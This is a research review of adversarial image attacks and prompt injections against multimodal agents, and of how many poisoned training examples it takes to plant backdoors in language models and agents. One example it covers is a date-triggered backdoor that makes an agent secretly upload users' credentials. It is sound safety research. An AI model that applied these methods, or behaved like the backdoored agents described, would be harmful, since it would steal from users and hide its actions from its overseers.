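An agent that misreads a screenshot may click, buy or send something, whereas a classifier only outputs a label. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) built 200 tasks on test versions of shopping, classified-advertising and forum websites. The adversary was an ordinary user, such as a seller, who could alter one picture in their own listing by changing each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 256. The picture took up less than 5% of the screenshot's pixels. An attack succeeded if it achieved a specific goal, such as making the agent choose the seller's product. Each task started on the page with the altered picture, so the success rates don't account for the chance that an agent never sees it.

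Some of the agents used a captioner, a small model that describes each picture in words for the main model. Since captioners are often publicly available, Wu and colleagues assumed that the adversary had the captioner's parameters and could alter the picture to make the captioner output an instruction instead of a description. The main model would then receive the instruction as ordinary text. The captioner produced the adversary's text 92% of the time. The agent then achieved the adversary's goal in 31% of tasks when its main model was GPT-4o, and in up to 67% when it was the older GPT-4V.

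If the agent had no such captioner, the adversary had to attack GPT-4o without access to its parameters. Wu and colleagues optimised the picture against four versions of CLIP, a publicly available model that matches pictures with descriptions, so that it matched a false description more closely and the true one less closely. This attack succeeded in 10% of tasks. Success rose to 19% when the agent first used GPT-4o to caption the pictures separately, which suggests that the rest of the screenshot had weakened the attack.

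They tested that possibility with an artificial task. They put an altered picture and three unaltered ones on a blank background and asked a model to select the picture that matched the adversary's false description. They varied the sizes of the pictures and the background, and whether accompanying text described the original picture. The shares in this table were calculated assuming that both the pictures and the background were square.

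| Side of altered picture (pixels) | Side of whole image (pixels) | Share of pixels | Success without accurate text | Success with accurate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2,048 | 0.4% | 29% | 13% |
| 256 | 2,048 | 1.6% | 40% | 33% |
| 128 | 512 | 6.3% | 45% | 22% |
| 256 | 512 | 25% | 55% | 38% |

This experiment comes closer than most image experiments to separating the altered share of an image from the number of altered pixels. When the altered picture stayed at 128 pixels a side and the background shrank, the picture's share of the image became 16 times larger, but the attack's success rate rose only from 29% to 45%, or from 13% to 22% when there was accurate text. A smaller share therefore protected the model, but much less than proportionally. The number of altered pixels also mattered, since with accurate text the larger picture succeeded more often at 1.6% of the image than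 the smaller one did at 6.3%. Accurate text reduced success by 7 to 23 percentage points. A model may shrink a large screenshot before processing it, which would remove some of the altered detail and make the effects of share and pixel count harder to separate.

How an agent uses its models can also change the attack's success rate, even when the adversary controls the same share of the input. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents that had an extra component to check their work or to choose between possible actions. The success rate fell from 31% to about 25% when the adversary could not affect this component. When the altered picture could mislead the component too, the rate rose to 36% with the checker and 38% with the component that chose actions.

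In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) gave the adversary a larger share of the screen and full access to the model. They attacked agents that use Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of models with public parameters, to control a Windows computer. One patch covered 1,000 by 1,000 pixels of a desktop background, or about 14% of the screenshot. Another was a picture of 900 by 900 pixels in a social media post, or about 12%. They changed pixel values by at most 25 levels out of 255, and on the desktop they made the changes much smaller towards the corners of the patch. They wanted the model to write an exact program of 33 or 52 tokens that would either fill the computer's memory or open a website.

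A patch optimised for one user request and one screenshot succeeded every time on that pair. It often worked with other requests too, but it failed every time when the icons or posts elsewhere on the screen were different. Patches of the same size optimised on 12 requests and 12 screenshots together succeeded every time on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots when the model always chose its most likely next token. They succeeded 75% to 90% of the time when the model sampled its tokens at random in the usual way. These general patches needed more computation, taking 20,000 to 28,000 rounds of adjustment compared with up to 3,000 for a patch made for one case.

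Aichberger and colleagues made one patch that worked at least nine times in ten on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision. It never worked on a fourth version, which they had left out of the optimisation, even though the fourth was the base model for one of the other three. Pixel share can't predict success when the same patch almost always works on one model and never works on a closely related one. An adversary who wants to attack a private model would need a method that transfers better, and Wu and colleagues' 10% shows that some transfer is possible.

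*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reported results from 600 cases on open computer-use agents, following each attack from the screenshot through the model's output to the action the software carried out. Success rates on its three measures were 84.5%, 47.0% and 20.3%, with the lowest for the full attack from start to finish. Much of the adversary's influence over a model may therefore never lead to a completed action, so studies that stop at the model's output can overstate the danger to users. A one-in-five success rate would still be serious for an agent with access to someone's files.

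### Instructions the agent can read

An adversary can also write a prompt injection on the screen in ordinary letters. Unlike altered pixels, this text does not rely on the model misperceiving anything. *SnapGuard* (2026) also distinguishes altered pixels from instructions displayed on a web page. Visible text needs no optimisation or access to the model, so the same message can work on models from different developers. However, a person watching the screen may notice it.

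*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents in 306 cases, with hostile instructions placed in pop-ups on imitation shopping, travel and news sites, and in messages and emails. These instructions were to take actions such as uploading or deleting a private file. Two of the agents could control a whole computer, and the attacks succeeded against them in 0% to 51% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The other six only used a web browser, and the attacks succeeded against them in 17% to 100% of cases. For the browser agent built on GPT-5, the rates were 50% by email and 96.5% on the shopping and news sites. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures do not describe current agents. The browser agents could also read the text in the page's code, so their results do not measure vision alone.

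Cao and colleagues' results varied greatly for reasons that have little to do with the area of the hostile text, which they didn't measure. They gave an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro ten email attacks in each of two situations and ran each attack three times. The agent attempted the hostile task 97% of the time when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but only 17% when asked for a summary. Replying involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send something may have seemed like part of the job. Similarly, one computer-use agent attempted 59% of the hostile tasks in pop-ups on the travel site but 19% on the news site. Cao and colleagues suggest that the pop-ups seemed out of place on a news site, where the user had only asked for a summary.

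The hostile message's position had a less consistent effect. In the messaging and email tests, the message appeared either in the agent's first screenshot or in a later one. Attacks were effective in both positions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable to the early message and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the later one.

For visible text, pixel count most plausibly matters as a minimum, since the letters must be large enough for the model to read. Above that size, there is no obvious reason why doubling the area of an instruction would make a model twice as likely to follow it. Larger text might still attract more attention, and an experiment that varied only letter size would help settle whether it does.

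*MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents on screenshots from ten mobile apps, with hostile content placed where ordinary users can post. All five were vulnerable, but how realistic a screenshot looked did not predict whether the attack succeeded. A filter that looks for visual flaws would therefore be a poor defence. The study had no matching test without hostile content, so some of the apparent successes could be the agents' ordinary mistakes.

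*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes an attack that adds genuine interface icons to a screenshot to distract agents, without using hidden changes or instructions. The models tested include Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each icon is harmless on its own, so a defence that only looks for suspicious text or unusual pixels could miss the attack.

An agent's own abilities can also limit what visible text achieves. In a separate test by Cao and colleagues, UI-TARS, a small model designed for controlling computers, attempted 79% of the hostile tasks on the shopping site but completed none because it could not carry out the steps. A more capable agent would not have this accidental protection. Aichberger and colleagues' patches avoid this limit by dictating the whole program, so the agent does not have to work out the steps itself.

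## Experiments that count poisoned training examples

Researchers can separate share from count more easily in training data than in images, because they can fix the number of poisoned examples and add more clean ones. In experiments that did this with language models, the number of poisoned examples was a much better predictor of whether a backdoor would form than their share of the data. The number needed ranged from a few dozen to over a thousand, depending on the backdoor. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

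### From shares to counts

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) reported the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training set. They added a small bright mark to some pictures of handwritten digits, gave those pictures wrong labels and trained a network on a mixture of marked and ordinary pictures. As the share of marked pictures rose, the backdoor became more reliable, but the network also made more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The attack still worked when marked pictures made up 10% of the training set. They assumed the adversary was a dishonest contractor who trains the network for someone else and can use any data, so such a large share was no obstacle.

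An outsider can poison fewer training examples than an insider. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) noted that most earlier work let the adversary poison a large proportion of the training set, such as 20%, and they counted poisoned images instead. They attacked a face-recognition network, and their dataset had around 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. Adding five noisy copies of one person's photograph, labelled as somebody else, made the network misidentify that person in all ten repetitions of the experiment. Adding 57 images made it misidentify people wearing a certain pair of purple sunglasses about 90% of the time.

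The number of poisoned images needed also depended on the trigger. Chen and colleagues attacked a second network, retraining only its last layer on poisoned data. When the trigger was a pattern of random noise blended into the photographs, 11 poisoned images gave almost 100% success. When it was a fainter cartoon picture, the attack needed 1,154 images to reach 93%. These experiments showed that a small number of images could be enough, but they did not vary the amount of clean data, so they can't show whether success depended on the number of poisoned images or their share of the training data.

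Research on pretraining language models returned to measuring poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned the models into chatbots. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. One made the model write gibberish when a trigger appeared, one made it repeat its private instructions, and one gave it a false belief or a preference for a certain product without any trigger. The fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive fine-tuning.

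Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with smaller amounts of poisoned data and found a clear effect at 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so reducing the share of poisoned tokens also reduced their number. To attack a model trained on ten trillion tokens, an adversary would need 100 million poisoned tokens if the share matters, but only one million if the number does.

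### 250 documents in 72 models

Souly and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, designed their experiment to distinguish these predictions. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget. The smallest model therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens.

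This gave eight combinations of model and dataset. For each one, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds, which set the random choices made in training, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. They scattered these documents at random through the training data.

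To test for the backdoor, Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)/T)

If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity of a text would be 10. Random tokens have much lower probabilities, so gibberish has a very high perplexity. Each model continued 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and the test measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of its continuations. A model that always wrote badly would therefore show little rise. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

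With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training for every size of model and dataset. With 100 documents, the attack failed for all of them. Since the experiment tested only these three amounts, the minimum for this backdoor could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents. Souly and colleagues do not explain why it falls in that range.

The failures with 100 documents are some of the best evidence against the idea that an attack needs a minimum share of the training data. The attack failed when 100 documents made up 0.0028% of the tokens in the smallest dataset, but it worked in the largest dataset with 250 documents, a share about one-seventeenth as large. The models in this comparison differ in size, but the pattern also holds among the smallest models alone. For them, the attack failed with 100 documents in 6 billion tokens but worked with 250 documents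 in 24 billion tokens, a smaller share of about 0.0018%.

Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, especially with 500 poisoned documents. The poisoned documents were scattered evenly, so every model had read about half of them by the middle of its training. At any given stage, the largest model had read as many poisoned documents as the smallest, but more than 20 times as much clean text.

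Zhang and colleagues' results roughly agree with this. They saw a clear effect with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' minimum comes to between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. The two studies used different documents and training data, and Zhang and colleagues tested their models after further fine-tuning, so the agreement could partly be luck.

In the twentyfold comparison, model size and clean data grew together, so the larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples could have made up for the dilution. Only the extra runs on half and twice the usual data varied the amount of clean text while holding model size fixed, and they covered a fourfold range. The results therefore support a constant number of poisoned examples when developers scale up models and data together, but they are weaker evidence about small models trained on far more data than usual.

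### Batches and gradient steps

Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor that made a model switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. Unlike a backdoor that produces gibberish, this one required the model to write coherent text of a particular kind. They would have liked to test a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, but a model fresh from pretraining has not learned to refuse them, so a trigger would have no refusals to override. To save money, they resumed training from a copy of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model saved halfway through its original training.

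In these runs, the share of poisoned samples varied from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate was similar for models trained on the same number of poisoned samples, even though a model at the lowest share needed 50 times as much data as one at the highest to reach that number. All the models were the same size, so differences in their ability to learn from fewer examples can't explain the result.

How the poisoned samples were grouped made some difference. A model in training reads a batch of samples, 1,024 in this case, and then makes one small change to its parameters, called a gradient step, based on their average. Souly and colleagues mixed clean batches with batches in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples were poisoned. The model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when they were more concentrated.

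The proposed explanation is that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. For example, 512 poisoned samples would influence only one step if they filled half of a single batch, but five steps if they made up 10% of each batch. In another test, fully poisoned batches produced a high success rate after about four steps. Those steps used some 4,100 samples, most of which probably added little.

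This could explain why the count stays constant in a realistic attack. If an adversary scatters 250 documents among many millions, two of them will rarely land in the same batch, so the number of poisoned documents nearly equals the number of gradient steps they influence. Adding clean data puts more clean steps between the poisoned steps but doesn't reduce the number of poisoned steps.

This explanation holds only if training steps on clean data don't undo what the model learns from poisoned data. That is plausible if the trigger never appears in clean text, as in Manoj and Blum's theorem about unused features. Souly and colleagues offered the explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it directly.

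One experiment tested whether earlier clean training makes a model harder to poison. It applied the same poisoned batches to copies of the Pythia model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. All three copies learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned batches, although the last had trained on four times as much clean data as the first.

### Fine-tuning on a hundred times more data

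Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the clean data over a wider range. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula,

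success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and n stops mattering. According to the formula, an adversary facing 100,000 examples needs only three or four more poisoned examples than one facing 1,000 to get the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so it isn't safe to extend this one far beyond the data.

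The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions and answers. The dataset also contained refusals of harmful requests with no trigger, but only one for each poisoned example. The experiment shows that irrelevant clean data offers little protection, but it did not test what would happen if a developer added a hundred refusals for every poisoned example.

GPT-3.5-turbo showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the language-switching backdoor's success rate past 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range was 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

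The GPT-3.5-turbo runs also give some support to the idea about gradient steps. Each batch held a single example, so every poisoned example had its own step. The learning rate controls the size of each step. When Souly and colleagues reduced it sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The model needed more poisoned examples when the steps were smaller, but far fewer than sixteen times as many. A developer's choice of learning rate can therefore affect the required count more than increasing the clean data a hundredfold does.

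### Clean data after the poison

Clean data had little effect when mixed with poisoned examples, but training on clean data afterwards weakened backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, then continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean data, during which the success rate fell slowly. How quickly it fell depended on how they had arranged the poisoned samples, but they had too few runs to identify a rule. In a separate run with only five poisoned batches, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much more clean training than the last.

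Some clean training may even help the adversary, because for a while it made the backdoor harder to discover by accident. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

In fine-tuning, the order of the examples mattered more. Poisoned examples worked best when they were shuffled through the dataset. If they all came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate of the Llama backdoor close to zero. If they all came last, 100 or more were very effective as long as the learning rate stayed constant. Late poisoning was much less successful when Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, as many developers do.

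In one experiment, the timing of the poisoned examples mattered as well as their number. Twenty were enough to teach Llama the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, after it had trained on thousands of harmless examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that the harmless training had changed the model in a way that made the backdoor harder to learn, but they have no good explanation for why.

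### A backdoor in an agent's actions

All of these backdoors change the text a model writes, but in *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted one that changes an agent's actions. When the date in the system instructions falls in a chosen year, the agent carries out the user's request and also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials to an outside location.

The researchers made two versions of each of about 3,200 software-engineering conversations. The clean version had an earlier date. The poisoned version had a date in the chosen year and included the extra command, but the agent's replies were unchanged and so never mentioned it. Agents trained on both versions ran the hidden command for at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger, while agents trained only on the clean versions never ran it. At the standard setting, the poisoned agents' replies never mentioned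 the upload, though a monitor that inspects commands could still catch it.

Pallakonda and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times to find how much poisoned data it takes to install a backdoor. They varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked for at least 90% of requests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed it, even when poisoned conversations made up almost 49% of the data. The backdoor was commonly installed once there were about 1,000.

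They also grouped the same runs by the poisoned share of the data:

| Poisoned share of conversations | Runs | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 (100%) |

Pallakonda and colleagues say that these figures show no steady trend. That seems too strong, since the installation rate rises with the share except for one dip. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold while the amount of poisoned data varied more than a hundredfold, so runs with a high share usually had a high count too. The 750-conversation threshold is better evidence that the count matters. Poisoning nearly half the data had no effect in runs below that threshold, but the backdoor often formed at a share of about 30% in runs above it.

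Training length complicates even this comparison. Every run went through its data twice, so adding clean conversations also added gradient steps. With the usual batch size of 32, a dataset of 750 poisoned and 795 clean conversations gives about 97 steps, while 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 clean ones give about 261. Most batches in either dataset would contain several poisoned conversations, so the model took many more steps on poisoned data with the larger dataset. Training longer on the smaller one might have installed the backdoor. But the number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because runs with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations also failed when they had the full set of clean ones.

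Near the threshold, the success rate could depend heavily on the random seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations, four runs that differed only in their seeds had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses, which measure how well a model fits its training data, were almost identical, so a developer watching the training would not have noticed which models had the backdoor. Four runs per combination are too few to estimate the chance of installing the backdoor with any particular number of poisoned conversations. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned conversations in this experiment, but an adversary who wanted to be nearly certain of success would need more.

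The ratio of poisoned to clean conversations did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned conversations did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors ran the command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations were the majority, only 7 of 27 were that selective. With the smallest clean set, the typical backdoored model ran the command on 94% of requests without the trigger, so anyone who watched its commands would soon notice the theft.

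### How far a constant count extends

The experiments suggest that each backdoor has its own minimum count, which depends on what the model must learn and how it is trained.

| Backdoor | Model | Range of clean data | Poisoned examples that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Four sizes, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 250, but not 100 |
| Switch to German | GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
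| Upload credentials | A 4-billion-parameter agent | 795 to 3,181 conversations | Often from about 1,000, never below 750 |

The agent may have needed more poison because its behaviour was more complicated, since it had to reproduce an exact command and also do the user's task, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the gap. The agent's trigger was one of several years that appeared in the training data, so the clean conversations directly taught the model what to do on other dates. A nonsense phrase is easier to distinguish from other text. The models, learning rates and standards for success also differed. A fair test would teach one model several behaviours with the same trigger and compare how many poisoned examples each behaviour needed.

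Such a test matters because Souly and colleagues did not study backdoors in agents and left open whether harder behaviour needs more data. Pallakonda and colleagues provide one example, but it involves fine-tuning, and the adversary controlled the whole training process. An outsider who publishes web pages can't choose the batch size, add matching clean conversations or repeat a run that fails. Hu and Hu (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since studied the harder case of planting agent backdoors through pretraining data.

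Souly and colleagues also didn't test models larger than 13 billion parameters. Developers now train leading models on many trillions of tokens, and ten trillion would be 38 times as much as the largest dataset in the experiment. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough, they would make up about four millionths of one percent of the data. Nothing in the results suggests that the pattern breaks down just above 13 billion parameters, but they don't rule out a slow increase in the number of documents needed that becomes important for much larger models. The experiments also left out the filters that developers use to clean their data. Zhang and colleagues note that a high-perplexity filter might catch gibberish, while poisoned documents in ordinary English would be more likely to get through.

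The largest uncertainty for users is whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive everything a developer does afterwards. Souly and colleagues took models with the language-switching backdoor and gave them a simple version of safety training, made up of German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 cut it almost to zero. This training directly opposed the planted behaviour, so a developer would have to guess what that behaviour was to do the same.

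Zhang and colleagues used more realistic post-training. Their gibberish backdoor survived it, but their backdoor for harmful requests did not. Their models had trained on only about 5% of the available data and often produced incoherent text when the harmful-request backdoor was triggered. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model might have learned that backdoor properly. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning. None of these experiments tested whether a small, fixed number of poisoned documents in large-scale pretraining could still cause a harmful action after a full modern post-training process.

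## Experiments where the share of poisoned data changes the result

The same number of poisoned examples can have different effects depending on how much clean data accompanies them. In some recent experiments, adding clean data weakened an attack, and in others it turned an apparently harmless set of poisoned examples into a working backdoor. These results are compatible with some backdoors needing a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, if the effect of clean data depends on its content. Clean data that contradicts the poison weakens it, while unrelated clean data often has little effect. Clean data that resembles the poison but lacks the trigger can even help a model learn the trigger. Some results also only seem to conflict because several experiments changed both the share and the number of poisoned examples.

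### A harmful command learned from web text

Hu and Hu tested whether an outsider could make an agent run a harmful command just by publishing documents that end up in its pretraining data. They trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean data to train each one as a command-line agent, which carries out requests by writing terminal commands. This later training used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then tasks that a program could mark. The adversary controlled at most 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and nothing else. The planted command downloads a script from the adversary's server and runs it, so the adversary could change what the attack does long after training.

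The experiments compared two kinds of trigger. The planted trigger was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so the adversary must put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The natural trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which an agent working on that company's computers would encounter in ordinary requests.

With a natural trigger, the adversary doesn't need to control any of the agent's run-time input. The user supplies the trigger without knowing it, so a filter that screens web pages and tool outputs for hostile text won't detect the attack. But the adversary can't choose when the backdoor activates and can only reach users whose work happens to include the trigger.

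Hu and Hu gave the agent 32 tries at each of about 1,000 prompts containing a trigger, and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the command appeared in at least one try. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the adversary needs to succeed only once. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the natural trigger and 10.5% with the planted one, averaged over three seeds. In a single try, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. Models trained without poisoned data never wrote the command.

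Most of the planted trigger's successes came from a minority of prompts. In the run where it worked best, a single try succeeded 4.0% of the time. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, at least one of 32 tries would have succeeded on about 73% of prompts, but the actual figure was 20%.

The gap between the triggers is hard to interpret because the tasks differed too. The natural trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is normal. The planted trigger appeared in unrelated jobs such as checking files and logs, and Hu and Hu excluded requests to download or install anything. Their checks for false alarms also used ordinary terminal tasks rather than set-up requests with other companies' paths. It therefore isn't clear how much the agent was responding to the company's name and how much to the kind of request.

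The wording of the poison mattered a great deal, even at the same share of the data. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent saw the trigger and replied with the command. Others stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary technical prose. With the natural trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 3.2% of the time with the imitated conversations and 92.7% of the time with the prose. Hu and Hu suggest that clean training can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than it can correct a false belief.

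### Lowering the dose

Hu and Hu also trained the largest model with fewer poisoned documents, using the planted trigger. Success in 32 tries was 20.0% with 0.1% of the data poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005% (2,500 documents). Each figure comes from a single run, and the 20.0% run was the highest of three at 0.1%, the lowest of which was 3.8%. The true decline may therefore be less steep.

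The two lowest results were 8 and 14 prompts out of about 1,000, so the slight rise between them is probably noise. Neither model wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests a weak backdoor. But some of the other poisoned models wrote it on up to 1.0% of prompts without the trigger, so the higher of the two results, 1.4%, is not far above the rate of accidental activation.

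Every model in this series was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents fell along with their share. The series therefore shows that the amount of poisoned data matters, but it can't separate the effect of the number from that of the share. The table combines this series with further runs from an appendix, in which smaller models had smaller training sets. All of the runs used the planted trigger, and the figure of 500,000 is an estimate from the number of tokens.

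| Poisoned documents | Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens | Success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 600 million | 15 billion | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 600 million | 15 billion | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 600 million | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
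| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Success rates don't consistently track either the share or the number of poisoned documents. With 50,000 documents, the smallest model had the highest share of poisoned data and the lowest success rate. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8%, but when Hu and Hu trained a model of the same size with ten times as many poisoned documents, at four times the share, three runs ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Differences between seeds probably explain much of this variation, and finding a pattern would take several runs per row.

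Hu and Hu's clearest result is that 250 documents had no effect. With the natural trigger, 250 documents also failed at all three model sizes, and 2,500 failed in the two smaller models. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could make a model write gibberish, but Hu and Hu's documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text. The two findings therefore don't directly contradict each other. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because 2,500 of Hu and Hu's documents contained slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250 and still had very little effect.

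### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, kept the poisoned examples fixed and added clean ones, which changed the poisoned share of the data but not the number of poisoned examples. Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They told a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained a certain first name. The lists contained no German, and fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on them did not make it answer questions in German, whether or not the questions contained the name.

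They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the original model had written for prompts with other names or no name, which cut the poisoned share from 100% to under 5%. After this training, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question included the trigger name and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone had not produced this backdoor.

Longer training does not explain the change. When trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture required, the model still never answered in German. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

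In another set of runs, Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and disappeared when all of them were. In a repeat with newly generated data, German answers were at 36.7% with 30% of the examples poisoned and peaked with 35% poisoned, so the rise and fall is more reliable than the exact numbers.

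The effect also appeared in tasks that did not involve subliminal learning:

| Fixed poisoned examples | Clean examples added | What the trigger caused | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | 100,000 number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| 600 outdated bird names | 20,000 current bird names | Answers in a 19th-century persona | 8% | 72% |
| 500 mislabelled handwritten digits | 9,000 correctly labelled digits | Misreading other digits as a 7 | 10% | 61% |

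In all three cases, the test inputs differed from the poisoned ones. In the digit experiment, the poisoned pictures showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, and on those digits the patch almost always worked, with or without clean data. Clean data affected whether the patch also worked on 5, 6, 8 and 9. It may therefore do more to spread a backdoor to new situations than to install it in the original one.

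### Why contrast can help

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a standard method that fits a weighted sum to data and penalizes large weights. In their model, each training example has up to two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger name. The fitted weights determine how much of the German trait is attributed to each feature.

With only poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always appear together, so nothing in the data indicates which of them goes with the trait. The learner links the trait almost entirely to the task, because the task is a much stronger feature than a single name and a small weight on it can account for the trait with little penalty. Ordinary questions don't involve continuing lists of numbers, so the trait doesn't appear when people ask them.

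Clean lists show the task without the trait, so a learner that linked the trait to the task would get every clean list wrong. It links the trait to the name instead. The backdoor now works because ordinary questions can contain the name.

The calculation is short. Let θ be the strength of the trait in a poisoned example, and let t and g be the parts that the learner attributes to the task and the trigger. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Leaving out random noise, the learner chooses t and g to minimise

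n_p(θ − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g²

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The clean examples add q·n_c·t², because they penalise the learner for attributing the trait to the task. The constants a and c are the penalties on the two weights, and c is much larger because the name is a weak feature. At the minimum, n_p(θ − t − g), (a + q·n_c)t and c·g are all equal. Writing everything in terms of g gives the fraction of the trait that the learner attributes to the trigger:

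g/θ = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the fraction is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples makes the last term tiny and raises the fraction to 0.76. The fraction can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data there is. This limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples but only 0.25 for 500. Under the formula, the fraction therefore depends on both the amount of contrasting clean data and the number of poisoned examples.

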